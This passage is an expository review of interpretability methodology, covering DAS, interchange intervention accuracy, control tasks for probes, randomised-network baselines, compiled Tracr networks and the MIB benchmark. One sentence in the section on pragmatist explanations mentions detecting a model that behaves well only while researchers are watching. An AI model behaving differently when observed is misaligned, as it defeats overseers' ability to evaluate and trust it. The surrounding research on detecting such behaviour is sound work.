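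In one search, Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork that connects the network's inputs to its output on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these 85 subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

The other search started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues wrote down two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. These mappings give each variable its own neurons, so the trick of putting the whole input into every coordinate doesn't explain the result.

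As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from parts, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its parts. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the implications for them are unclear.

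The counts probably exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network might compute the same thing twice. Even if a subnetwork can compute XOR after everything else is removed, the full network may not use it to do so. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, so few tests could expose a wrong interpretation. But the perfect mappings for two different algorithms are still a problem for anyone who takes a high IIA as proof that the network uses a particular one.

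*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the data are too limited to choose between the explanations, and restricting which ones count helps. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that could each produce the behavior alone, and researchers need more targeted interventions. Both seem to apply to the XOR network.

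### Whether control is enough

Geiger and colleagues count a network as implementing an algorithm if we can control the network through the algorithm's variables, whatever translation between the two that requires. On a common view, explaining something causally means saying what would happen if things were different and how to change the outcome. A perfect translation lets us do this for every variable in the algorithm. We can also change one variable without changing the others, or combine several changes and predict the result. Anyone who thinks implementation requires more than this has to say what is missing without appealing to control.

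Most obviously, passing doesn't distinguish one algorithm from another, since every algorithm for the task passes. Geiger and colleagues accept this and add that the claim that a network implements an algorithm may be true but explain very little. The control may also exist only in principle. The theorem guarantees a map for the identity of the first object, but Sutter and colleagues never found it through training.

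On this view, the evidence needed is near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for all the variables, including when several are swapped at once, and any reversible map is allowed. The stored-answer circuit meets this standard. Control is therefore a reasonable way to define "implements" but a poor way to define "the network's own", because the network may never perform the steps that the map adds.

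### Simple and natural mappings

Most philosophers who reject Putnam's conclusion put limits on the mapping. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen who have defended computational theories of mind, generally in this way. Many of them are realists about computation, who think that whether a system runs a program doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or interests (Sprevak 2012, *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*). A realist can accept more than one true description of the same system. Chalmers, for example, expects most systems to implement several programs at once, much as one computer can run several.

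The possibility of error is a reason to value simplicity. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can speak of a network making an error only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits the network more accurately. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it treats as the same although the objects differ. We can say that it misrepresents this pair if we describe the network with the simple rule for sameness, but a rule that includes the exception fits the network perfectly and implies no error.

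But nobody has a neutral measure of simplicity or naturalness. Putnam's states look contrived because they group unrelated conditions of the rock, but Sprevak notes that legitimate physical states do this too. A computer's memory can represent the same value by different electrical signals in different places. Similarly, the variables in each of the two equality circuits look like artificial combinations of the other's. Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation of their network, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

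Neural networks have an advantage over rocks here because researchers know every connection. In the stored-answer circuit, the connections show that the output reads the stored answer and nothing reads the left comparison. This is true however we describe the circuit's states. Someone who holds this view should therefore fix the class of maps before the experiment, report the simplest map that works, and check that later layers read the variable in that form. This last check is difficult in a large model, and it can't establish whether the neurons, heads or layers are the right parts to analyze.

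### Learning and new inputs

Geiger and colleagues look beyond control when they discuss explanation rather than implementation. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a network does, and they usually want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. If a child does the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down.

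The two ways of computing the stored answer differ in the same way. Comparing pairs and counting 1s give the same output on every input made of 0s and 1s, but their outputs can differ when there is a third symbol. For the input (2, 0, 1, 1), only the right pair matches, so the answer should be 0, but the number of 1s is even, so a circuit that counts them outputs 1. The concept "these two match" would let us predict the behavior of a circuit that compares pairs, but would mislead us about one that counts 1s.

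This gives us a reason to care about the network's own variables that controlling the network does not, and it makes the claim testable. But a failure on new inputs doesn't always count against a concept. A network may correctly compare pairs of symbols it knows and be unable to process one it hasn't learned, just as a person can understand multiplication without being able to read Roman numerals. Success doesn't prove that the concept is the network's own either, since some flexible maps also worked on new objects in networks with random weights. The most useful evidence would be a prediction, made in advance, about inputs on which rival algorithms give different answers, or about what the network will learn next.

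### Explanations as tools

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatist approach. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and judges it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions, rather than searching for one true algorithm. Researchers have to specify the questions and how much each matters, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They should also report their uncertainty and compare their result with that of applying the same method to a suitable alternative, such as a randomised network.

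This approach can settle disputes in which both sides would otherwise keep repeating the same arguments. Méloux and colleagues use the argument over dormant pathways as an example. Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides say whether they want to change GPT-2's answer or to know how GPT-2 normally produces it.

Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatists still face this problem. An intervention's success on a test matters because we expect it to succeed elsewhere, and we have grounds to expect that only if the test has ruled out other accounts of the model's internals that fit the result but predict failure elsewhere. For example, an edit to a model's facts can stop working when someone paraphrases the question. A tool meant to catch a model that behaves well only while researchers are watching has to work beyond the examples they have.

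Joshi and colleagues don't demand a unique explanation either. They ask which explanations the available evidence can't distinguish, and whether the difference matters for the task. For example, outputs alone can't distinguish the two equality circuits, but deleting the left comparison can. Steering may require only finding the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual concepts within it. This seems a better standard than either uniqueness or usefulness alone, though it depends on researchers thinking of the relevant alternatives.

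### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a rule that researchers could follow without agreeing on any of this. They say authors should state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it, then list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. For each core assumption, authors should test it, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the assumptions failed.

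For a DAS experiment, the list of assumptions might include that variables lie in linear subspaces, that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the input pairs include cases where rival algorithms give different outputs. Lin and Liu model this practice on econometrics, where stating assumptions has clarified what disputes about causes are about, though it hasn't ended them. Their main example is the original study of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object. The study didn't state the assumption that its swaps leave dormant pathways inactive, and Makelov and colleagues later showed that swapping subspaces can activate them.

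Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the sample isn't representative, and only one person coded them. A larger audit also found no such section in any of 30 papers, but it is weak evidence about what those papers disclose, because its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where a section of the main text would not appear.

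The rule takes little effort to follow, and it would have exposed several of the disagreements over DAS earlier. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that researchers will fill the new section with boilerplate. Listing assumptions honestly also doesn't make them true or settle which translations to allow. A researcher could openly assume that any reversible map is acceptable and report that the stored-answer circuit compares the right pair, though readers would at least know which assumption to reject.

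## Testing against untrained networks and meaningless labels

Researchers can check some of these assumptions without first agreeing on what implementation means. They replace the trained network with an untrained one, or the labels with arbitrary ones, so that the concept can't be part of anything the network learned. Then they run the whole method and see how much it still finds. If DAS reached an IIA of 90 percent on a trained network and 85 percent on the same network with random weights, little of the high score would be due to what the network had learned.

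### Arbitrary labels for probes

Control tasks were first used to test probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might read the part of speech from the activation, or it might recognise the word and memorise its usual tag. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they gave each word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word.

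Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random ones right, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones. With 10 hidden units, its accuracy was 97.2 percent and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

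ELMo's second layer also differed from an untrained network much more in selectivity than in accuracy. A linear probe got 96.6 percent of the real tags right from the second layer and 96.3 percent from the untrained network, which received ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute the difference in selectivity to individual words being harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so that the probe had to rely on something else.

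A probe's selectivity depends partly on how easy the control task is, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the representation encodes the property. Barez and colleagues still interpret it that way in their 2026 survey, which presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

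*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, and an activation can identify the word, so a high score on them may reflect information in the activation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

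A control task is most useful when its labels match the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The paper therefore uses two controls. The first gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the position doesn't help. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the gap averaged 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

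### Arbitrary outputs for interventions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted selectivity to interventions. They used 29 grammatical tasks in which a sentence can continue in one of two ways. After "The author near the senators", the next word should be "is", and after "The authors near the senators" it should be "are". They swapped a single direction between two such sentences in Pythia models and measured how far the swap moved the model from the base's word, y_b, towards the source's word, y_s:

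effect = log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p′(y_s)/p′(y_b) ]

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for a word on the base sentence before and after the swap. Suppose "is" is 8 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 8 times as likely as "is" afterwards. The effect is log(8 × 8), or about 4.2.

For the control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give". The intervention then has to make the model output "give" where it should have output "are", a connection the model had no reason to learn. Suppose the two words start out equally likely, and DAS finds a direction that makes "give" 20 times as likely as "dog". The control effect is log 20, or about 3.0. Subtracting it from the original effect of 4.2 gives a selectivity of 1.2. DAS could then achieve most of the original effect with arbitrary words.

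The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for three of the models. The probe's direction comes from an ordinary linear probe, and the mean difference is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of sentence.

| Model size | Measure | DAS | Probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Effect | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 14 million | Selectivity | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
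| 1 billion | Effect | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 |
| 1 billion | Selectivity | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | Effect | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 |
| 6.9 billion | Selectivity | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Selectivity can exceed the effect because Arora and colleagues subtract the control effect at each site before picking the best position in each layer.

DAS had by far the largest effects, but the probe was more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

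This control is only partly meaningless, however, because "dog" and "give" still divide the sentences into singular and plural, a distinction that the activations contain. When DAS succeeds on the control, it has connected a real distinction to an arbitrary output rather than invented the distinction. The control is also easier on probes, which don't use the output words, so renaming those words leaves a probe's direction unchanged. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt the route from the subspace to the output, as with dormant pathways, but it is weaker evidence about whether the activation contains the concept.

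### Untrained networks in the first DAS papers

In their founding paper, Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which did no better than guessing on hierarchical equality. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. That seems right for small layers, but the result for large ones suggests that with enough random neurons, some directions will partly do what the hypothesis requires. Sutter and colleagues later got much higher scores from untrained networks by using non-linear maps.

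Wu and colleagues compared Alpaca with a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture but couldn't do the price task. In the random network's first layer, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of 0 to 69 percent, depending on the position. The highest score was well below Alpaca's 90 percent and close to the 66 percent that always giving the most common answer would have scored. At the sites that scored near 66 percent, DAS made the network output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could also push the same network towards outputting "dog" and "give".

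The random network's IIA fell to 0 percent on every check with changed prompts, while the alignments in Alpaca held up. This is good evidence that the two results differ in kind. Wu and colleagues also report 0 percent after moving the learned rotation to a second random network, but this is weaker evidence because a rotation fitted to one network's neurons would probably fail in any separately initialised network, even a trained one. The comparison between Alpaca and the random network is also uneven because they searched seven layers of Alpaca and only one of the random network.

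### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. One example is finding SAE features with plausible descriptions in random transformers.

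The paper's own demonstration uses the language model BERT with all its weights randomised. The network processes 300 film reviews, and each layer's activations are averaged over each review. Some components of these averages correlate with whether the review is positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because a random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are good clues to its sentiment.

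The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised ones instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a score, such as probe accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomise the network B times and run the whole method on each version, including the training of any probe or rotation.
3. Count how many of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one.

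The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 2 out of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p = 3/101, or about 0.03. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 networks and just under 0.05 with 20. Running this test on a probe takes little compute, but DAS would need a new search on every randomised network, which could take a lot of compute for a large model.

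Three probing experiments with 100 randomised networks each show how much the baseline matters:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models. The advantage over them did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised models.
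- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the randomised models kept their trained word vectors. A linear probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, it explained about 38 percent. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, and by the end they were clearly better than the random ones.

Despite the first two results, BERT may still have information about sentiment, and most of its layers may still have information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words, and the test measures only what training added to it. This is the right measure for a claim that the model computed something. But a network can also rely on information that was almost fully available in its input, and a probe would then show little or no gain over a randomised network.

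### Choosing the comparison

Full randomisation destroys everything that training produced, so it can't show which part of the training mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several narrower comparisons, which suit different questions:

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| All the weights except the word vectors | Was the structure already in the word vectors? |
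| The weights of one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The directions of the activations, with a random rotation | Does the result depend on these particular neurons or directions? |
| The stage of training, with partly trained versions | Does the structure appear when the network learns the task? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Could the method fit labels that have no connection to the inputs? |

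Randomly rotating a network's activations preserves all their information, along with every distance and angle, so a linear probe trained afterwards can do just as well as before. The comparison is therefore useful for testing claims about individual neurons, but not claims about what a linear probe can read. To test an intervention, a researcher could rotate the activations before they reach later layers. If DAS still worked, its success wouldn't depend on how those layers had learned to use the variable.

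Wu and colleagues ran a different comparison on Alpaca, replacing the rotation DAS had learned with a random one. That comparison shows whether the choice of directions matters, but it uses the same trained network both times.

In the Pythia experiments of Sutter and colleagues, partly trained versions gave the most informative comparison. The linear map's score rose with the model's ability, while the eight-layer map's score didn't. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues followed two tasks through training and found that DAS had some effect at every stage, even in a newly initialised model. We can therefore learn little from the presence of an effect, and more from how much it grows during training.

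### Searching many layers and positions

The problem shown in the original salmon study also affects searches for a variable. Suppose a researcher tests 100 sites with 100 pairs each, and the true IIA is 50 percent at every site. Chance alone will make the measured scores vary by about 5 points around 50, so the best of the 100 will typically be 62 or 63 percent. With 1,000 pairs per site, it will be about 54 percent. Many studies report only the best site, which makes this noise look like a finding.

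Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers statistical tools for this. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the score should cover, and then reports a confidence interval instead of a single number. When the number of pairs is fixed in advance, the simplest formula gives the number needed for a margin of error ε:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. For a margin of 5 points and δ = 0.05, the researcher needs 738 pairs. To scan K sites, the researcher can divide δ by K. With 100 sites, δ becomes 0.0005 for each, which requires 1,659 pairs per site, a little more than twice as many. The correction works only if K includes everything the researcher tried, such as different subspace sizes and hypotheses.

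Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments than a simpler version. Another technique lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the average still describes the original set.

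The experiments also show why researchers have to state the set of interventions. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. When each retained unit had a 50 percent chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the full network 69 percent of the time. When the chance was 10 percent, the same version agreed 99 percent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90 percent agreement.

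These tests cannot rule out an intervention that reliably works for the wrong reason. In the three-unit network with a dormant pathway, the misleading direction has an IIA of 100 percent on every pair, so it would pass easily. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

### A search that found almost nothing

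DAS cannot impose every variable on every trained network, as the search for a carry variable mentioned earlier shows. If it could, a high IIA would not be evidence that a network uses the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examined two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after fine-tuning on example answers and one after further training that ended with reinforcement learning. Linear probes could decode the carries from both versions' activations.

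The interventions used pairs of addition problems in which only one problem had a carry into a chosen column. For example, 2314 + 1523 is 3837, with no carry into the tens column. If a swap inserts a carry there, the tens digit should rise from 3 to 4, making the answer 3847. The pairs were chosen so that no other digit should change.

Boundless DAS produced the exact predicted answer on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6 percent) in the first version and on eight (12.5 percent) in the second. Every pair requires a change, so doing nothing would score 0, and these figures aren't comparable with scores on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gives about 50 percent. With so few pairs, the true rate in the second version could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 23 percent. Steering along the probes' directions also failed to control the carry. Replacing whole layer 27 activations for the eight tokens before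 the column's calculation never gave the predicted answer on a separate set of 64 pairs.

The failure shows that a carry can be easy to read but hard to control, and that training a rotation towards a desired output doesn't guarantee success on new problems. This makes a high IIA elsewhere more informative.

This result doesn't rule out a carry variable in the model. The paper mentions several other explanations: the variable could be non-linear or spread over several places, the search could have used the wrong sites or trained poorly, or "carry" could be the wrong abstraction. The model also writes out its working, so it might recompute the carry from the previous column after a swap.

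### Passing with the wrong label

An untrained network is a weak baseline for an intervention, because it can't do the task and its later layers haven't been trained to use the variable. A closer comparison would be a network trained on a similar task that doesn't require the concept. Ravichander and colleagues used such networks in their experiment on tense, and probes still detected tense in them.

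A large advantage over an untrained network shows only that training mattered. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe for black and white discs did far better on the trained network than on one with random weights. The comparison correctly showed that the network had learned something about the board, but it did not show that the network's own categories were "mine" and "yours". Any label closely related to what a network has learned will pass this test.

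## Testing on networks whose algorithm is known

To catch a label that is wrong but closely related to the right one, a researcher has to know which variables the network uses. Nobody knows this for an ordinary language model, but researchers can build networks whose variables they know. They can then check whether a method finds those variables and whether it rejects plausible ones that the network doesn't use. The second check is essential because a method that accepts every hypothesis would pass the first.

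### Three ways to know the answer

The simplest way is to set the weights by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden units:

- unit 1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- unit 2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers True if the units add up to more than 1, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose a researcher claims that unit 1 holds p and unit 2 holds q. If the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0, swapping unit 1 should make p and q both 1, but the units then hold 0.45 and 0.5, and the network answers False. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25 percent even though the network is right on every ordinary input.

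Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for a single step on one failed swap. Afterwards all 32 swaps worked, and the network's answers to ordinary inputs were unchanged. This method, called interchange intervention training, uses the same kind of counterfactual labels as DAS, but it changes the network to fit the hypothesis instead of searching for directions that fit the network.

Even here, the score depends on the alignment map. The two units together determine p and q exactly, so a linear map not restricted to perpendicular directions would have scored 100 percent before the extra training.

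Another way is to write a program and compile it into a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One of their programs gives, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles the program roughly as follows:

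1. It breaks the program into operations and works out which values each one can produce. Here, one operation marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, and another averages the marks so far.
2. It turns each operation into a component. The marking becomes an MLP layer, because it concerns one token at a time, and the averaging becomes an attention head.
3. It places the components in layers, so that the marks exist before the head averages them.
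4. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and writes out the weights.

The finished network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share. A method that looks for the mark should find that one dimension. We can also write an incorrect description of the algorithm, in which the network counts the x's and then divides by the number of tokens. This gives the same answers, but the network has no variable for the count, so a good method should reject the description.

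The third way is to use interchange intervention training on a larger scale, as in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). The original method swaps only the components that the researcher has matched to a variable, so the remaining components can still contribute to the output. *InterpBench* uses a stricter version that also swaps the remaining components and penalises any change this causes in the output. It includes 86 small transformers trained this way, 85 to follow the structure of compiled programs and one to follow a simplified account of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object.

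Swapping the components outside the intended circuit often changed the output after the original training but rarely did after the strict version. Setting those components to zero could still change it. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but they add that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

Compiled networks are better evidence than the trained networks about whether interventions mislead, because we know the compiled networks' variables from their weights. In the trained networks, the main evidence that the variables are there is that swaps work.

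### Which measures catch a planted error

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, applied the same logic beyond neural networks. They collected ten simulated systems, each with an agreed high-level explanation. These included a gas, explained by the ideal gas law; individual predators and prey, explained by equations for their populations; the transistors of the 6502 processor, explained by its instructions; a gene network; and a Tracr transformer that ranks tokens by size. The team wrote each translation between a system and its explanation by hand, then made broken versions, for example by reversing the ranking rule.

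They tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Some compare outputs, some compare how strongly each input affects the output, and some, such as probe accuracy, look for information in internal states. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones.

Méloux and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It sets variables in the explanation to random values, puts the system into a matching state, and averages the difference between the results. Some runs also add noise to parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if those parts are irrelevant. They compared the measures on six small examples, each with a planted error that ordinary outputs don't reveal:

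| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without noise | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| It omits a backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| It has an intermediate value of 3x instead of 2x, and a later step that compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| It treats a side effect as a step towards the output | caught | caught | caught |
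| It has the wrong rule for a state that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| It treats a real step as a side effect | missed | caught | caught |

IIA appears to perform poorly here, but two of its results are unexpected. It caught the fifth error, which a standard interchange intervention should have missed because it copies states from real inputs and can't reach a state that no input produces. It missed the sixth, which a standard intervention should have caught because swapping a real step changes the system's output when the explanation predicts no change. The study's version of IIA therefore seems to differ from the one in DAS experiments.

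A standard version would probably still catch only two of the six errors, but most of the misses would be defensible if the goal is to explain what a network does on ordinary inputs. The omitted resource and the backup path have no effect until the noise activates them, much as dormant pathways do. If dormant pathways are as common in language models as Makelov and colleagues expect, CAE with noise could reject explanations that are correct for every ordinary input.

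Whether 3x is an error depends on what we take the internal state to mean. For x = 3, the system's intermediate value is 6, and its next step adds 3 to give 9. Under the explanation, the same state stands for 9, and the next step takes two thirds of it and adds 3, which also gives 9. CAE detects the error because the researchers fixed in advance that a state of 6 means 6. In DAS, the meanings come from the high-level causal model, so 3x is just 2x in other units.

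The study also provides little evidence about hidden variables in neural networks. The explanation of its only transformer has variables for the network's inputs (tokens) and outputs (the tokens' ranks), but none for anything in between. At most two of the ten systems have parts that the explanation omits and the noise could disturb. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates a translation someone has already chosen and doesn't by itself rule out contrived ones.

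In compiled transformers of increasing size, Méloux and colleagues planted an error that appears only when the first token is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect it grew as that case became rarer, not as the network became more complex. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, detecting the failure would take a few thousand random tests.

### A benchmark without a known answer

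*MIB* introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on ordinary language models. One of its two parts tests how well methods locate causal variables in five tasks: multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities from RAVEL, and indirect object identification. The developers wrote a high-level causal model for each task.

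For multiple choice, the causal model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up its label. Suppose the base input's choices are labeled A to D and the fourth is right, while the source input's are labeled Q to T and the second is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the network answer "B", while replacing the base's answer label with the source's should make it answer "R". Because the expected outputs differ, the test can distinguish the two variables.

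The developers compared DAS with masks trained to select existing features to swap. The features were neurons, SAE features or principal components. They also tried swapping the whole activation, which requires no training. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each score is the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
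|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions: answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Science questions: answer | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Cities: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

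DAS had the best average in every row, and SAE features did worse than plain neurons. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the developers measured error instead of IIA and did not test SAEs. DAS was again the best method there, though only narrowly for the name's position. In Gemma-2 2B, no method found the carry better than chance.

These scores measure agreement with a causal model that the developers proposed. Nobody knows whether Llama works out the position of an answer before its label, so *MIB* can't establish that DAS identified the networks' actual variables more often than SAEs did. DAS was the only method whose features were trained on the proposed model, and the developers weren't surprised that it scored highest. An SAE could score badly because its features match the network's own categories and the proposed variable doesn't. The low scores for the carry are as ambiguous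 as the failed search in Olmo.

The benchmark's other part, on finding circuits, includes one network whose circuit is known, built with the method from InterpBench. The most direct way to search for a circuit is to swap one connection at a time and measure the effect. In GPT-2, on indirect object identification, this search found the circuits that best matched the model's behaviour. But on the network with a known circuit for the same task, it scored 0.28 at ranking real connections above false ones, the lowest of any method. Random rankings scored 0.44 and the best method scored 0.81. The developers suggest that they gave this slow search too few examples.

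*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in an open competition on the benchmark, methods that used non-linear functions during training were substantially better at locating causal variables. This could mean that some variables are non-linear, but Sutter and colleagues showed that non-linear maps can also score highly for variables that a network doesn't use. A benchmark without a known answer can't distinguish the two cases.

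### Whether built networks are too clean

The main objection to built networks is that they are much tidier than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero, that none of its features share directions, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A method that works on a Tracr transformer could therefore fail on a language model, where thousands of features overlap.

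Making a compiled network messier can change how it works, so that the program it was compiled from no longer describes it exactly. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, using a projection trained to keep each layer's output close to the original. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original network represented each token's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single number.

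The strictly trained networks have weights distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and they respond more like them when a circuit-finding method removes components. But they are still very small, and each does only one task. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes distilling a compiled algorithm into a larger, pre-trained language model. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from weights that implement a known algorithm and keeps later training close to that algorithm. Both approaches still require checking that the model uses the algorithm it was given and doesn't reach the same answer another way.

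Defenders of built networks reply that failure on an easy case still counts against a method. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover the circuits in built networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models either. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from neuroscience. In a 2017 study, Jonas and Kording applied the field's standard tools to a simple microprocessor and failed to recover how it was organised, although they could observe every part of it.

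The reply is mostly right, but a built network can also be hard to interpret for reasons that don't apply to trained ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap worked. This may explain why some methods that rely on gradients did badly. They also left out SAEs because testing them on networks with so few features would show little about how well they work. A failure therefore counts against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present in an ordinary network.

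### Two networks that behave alike

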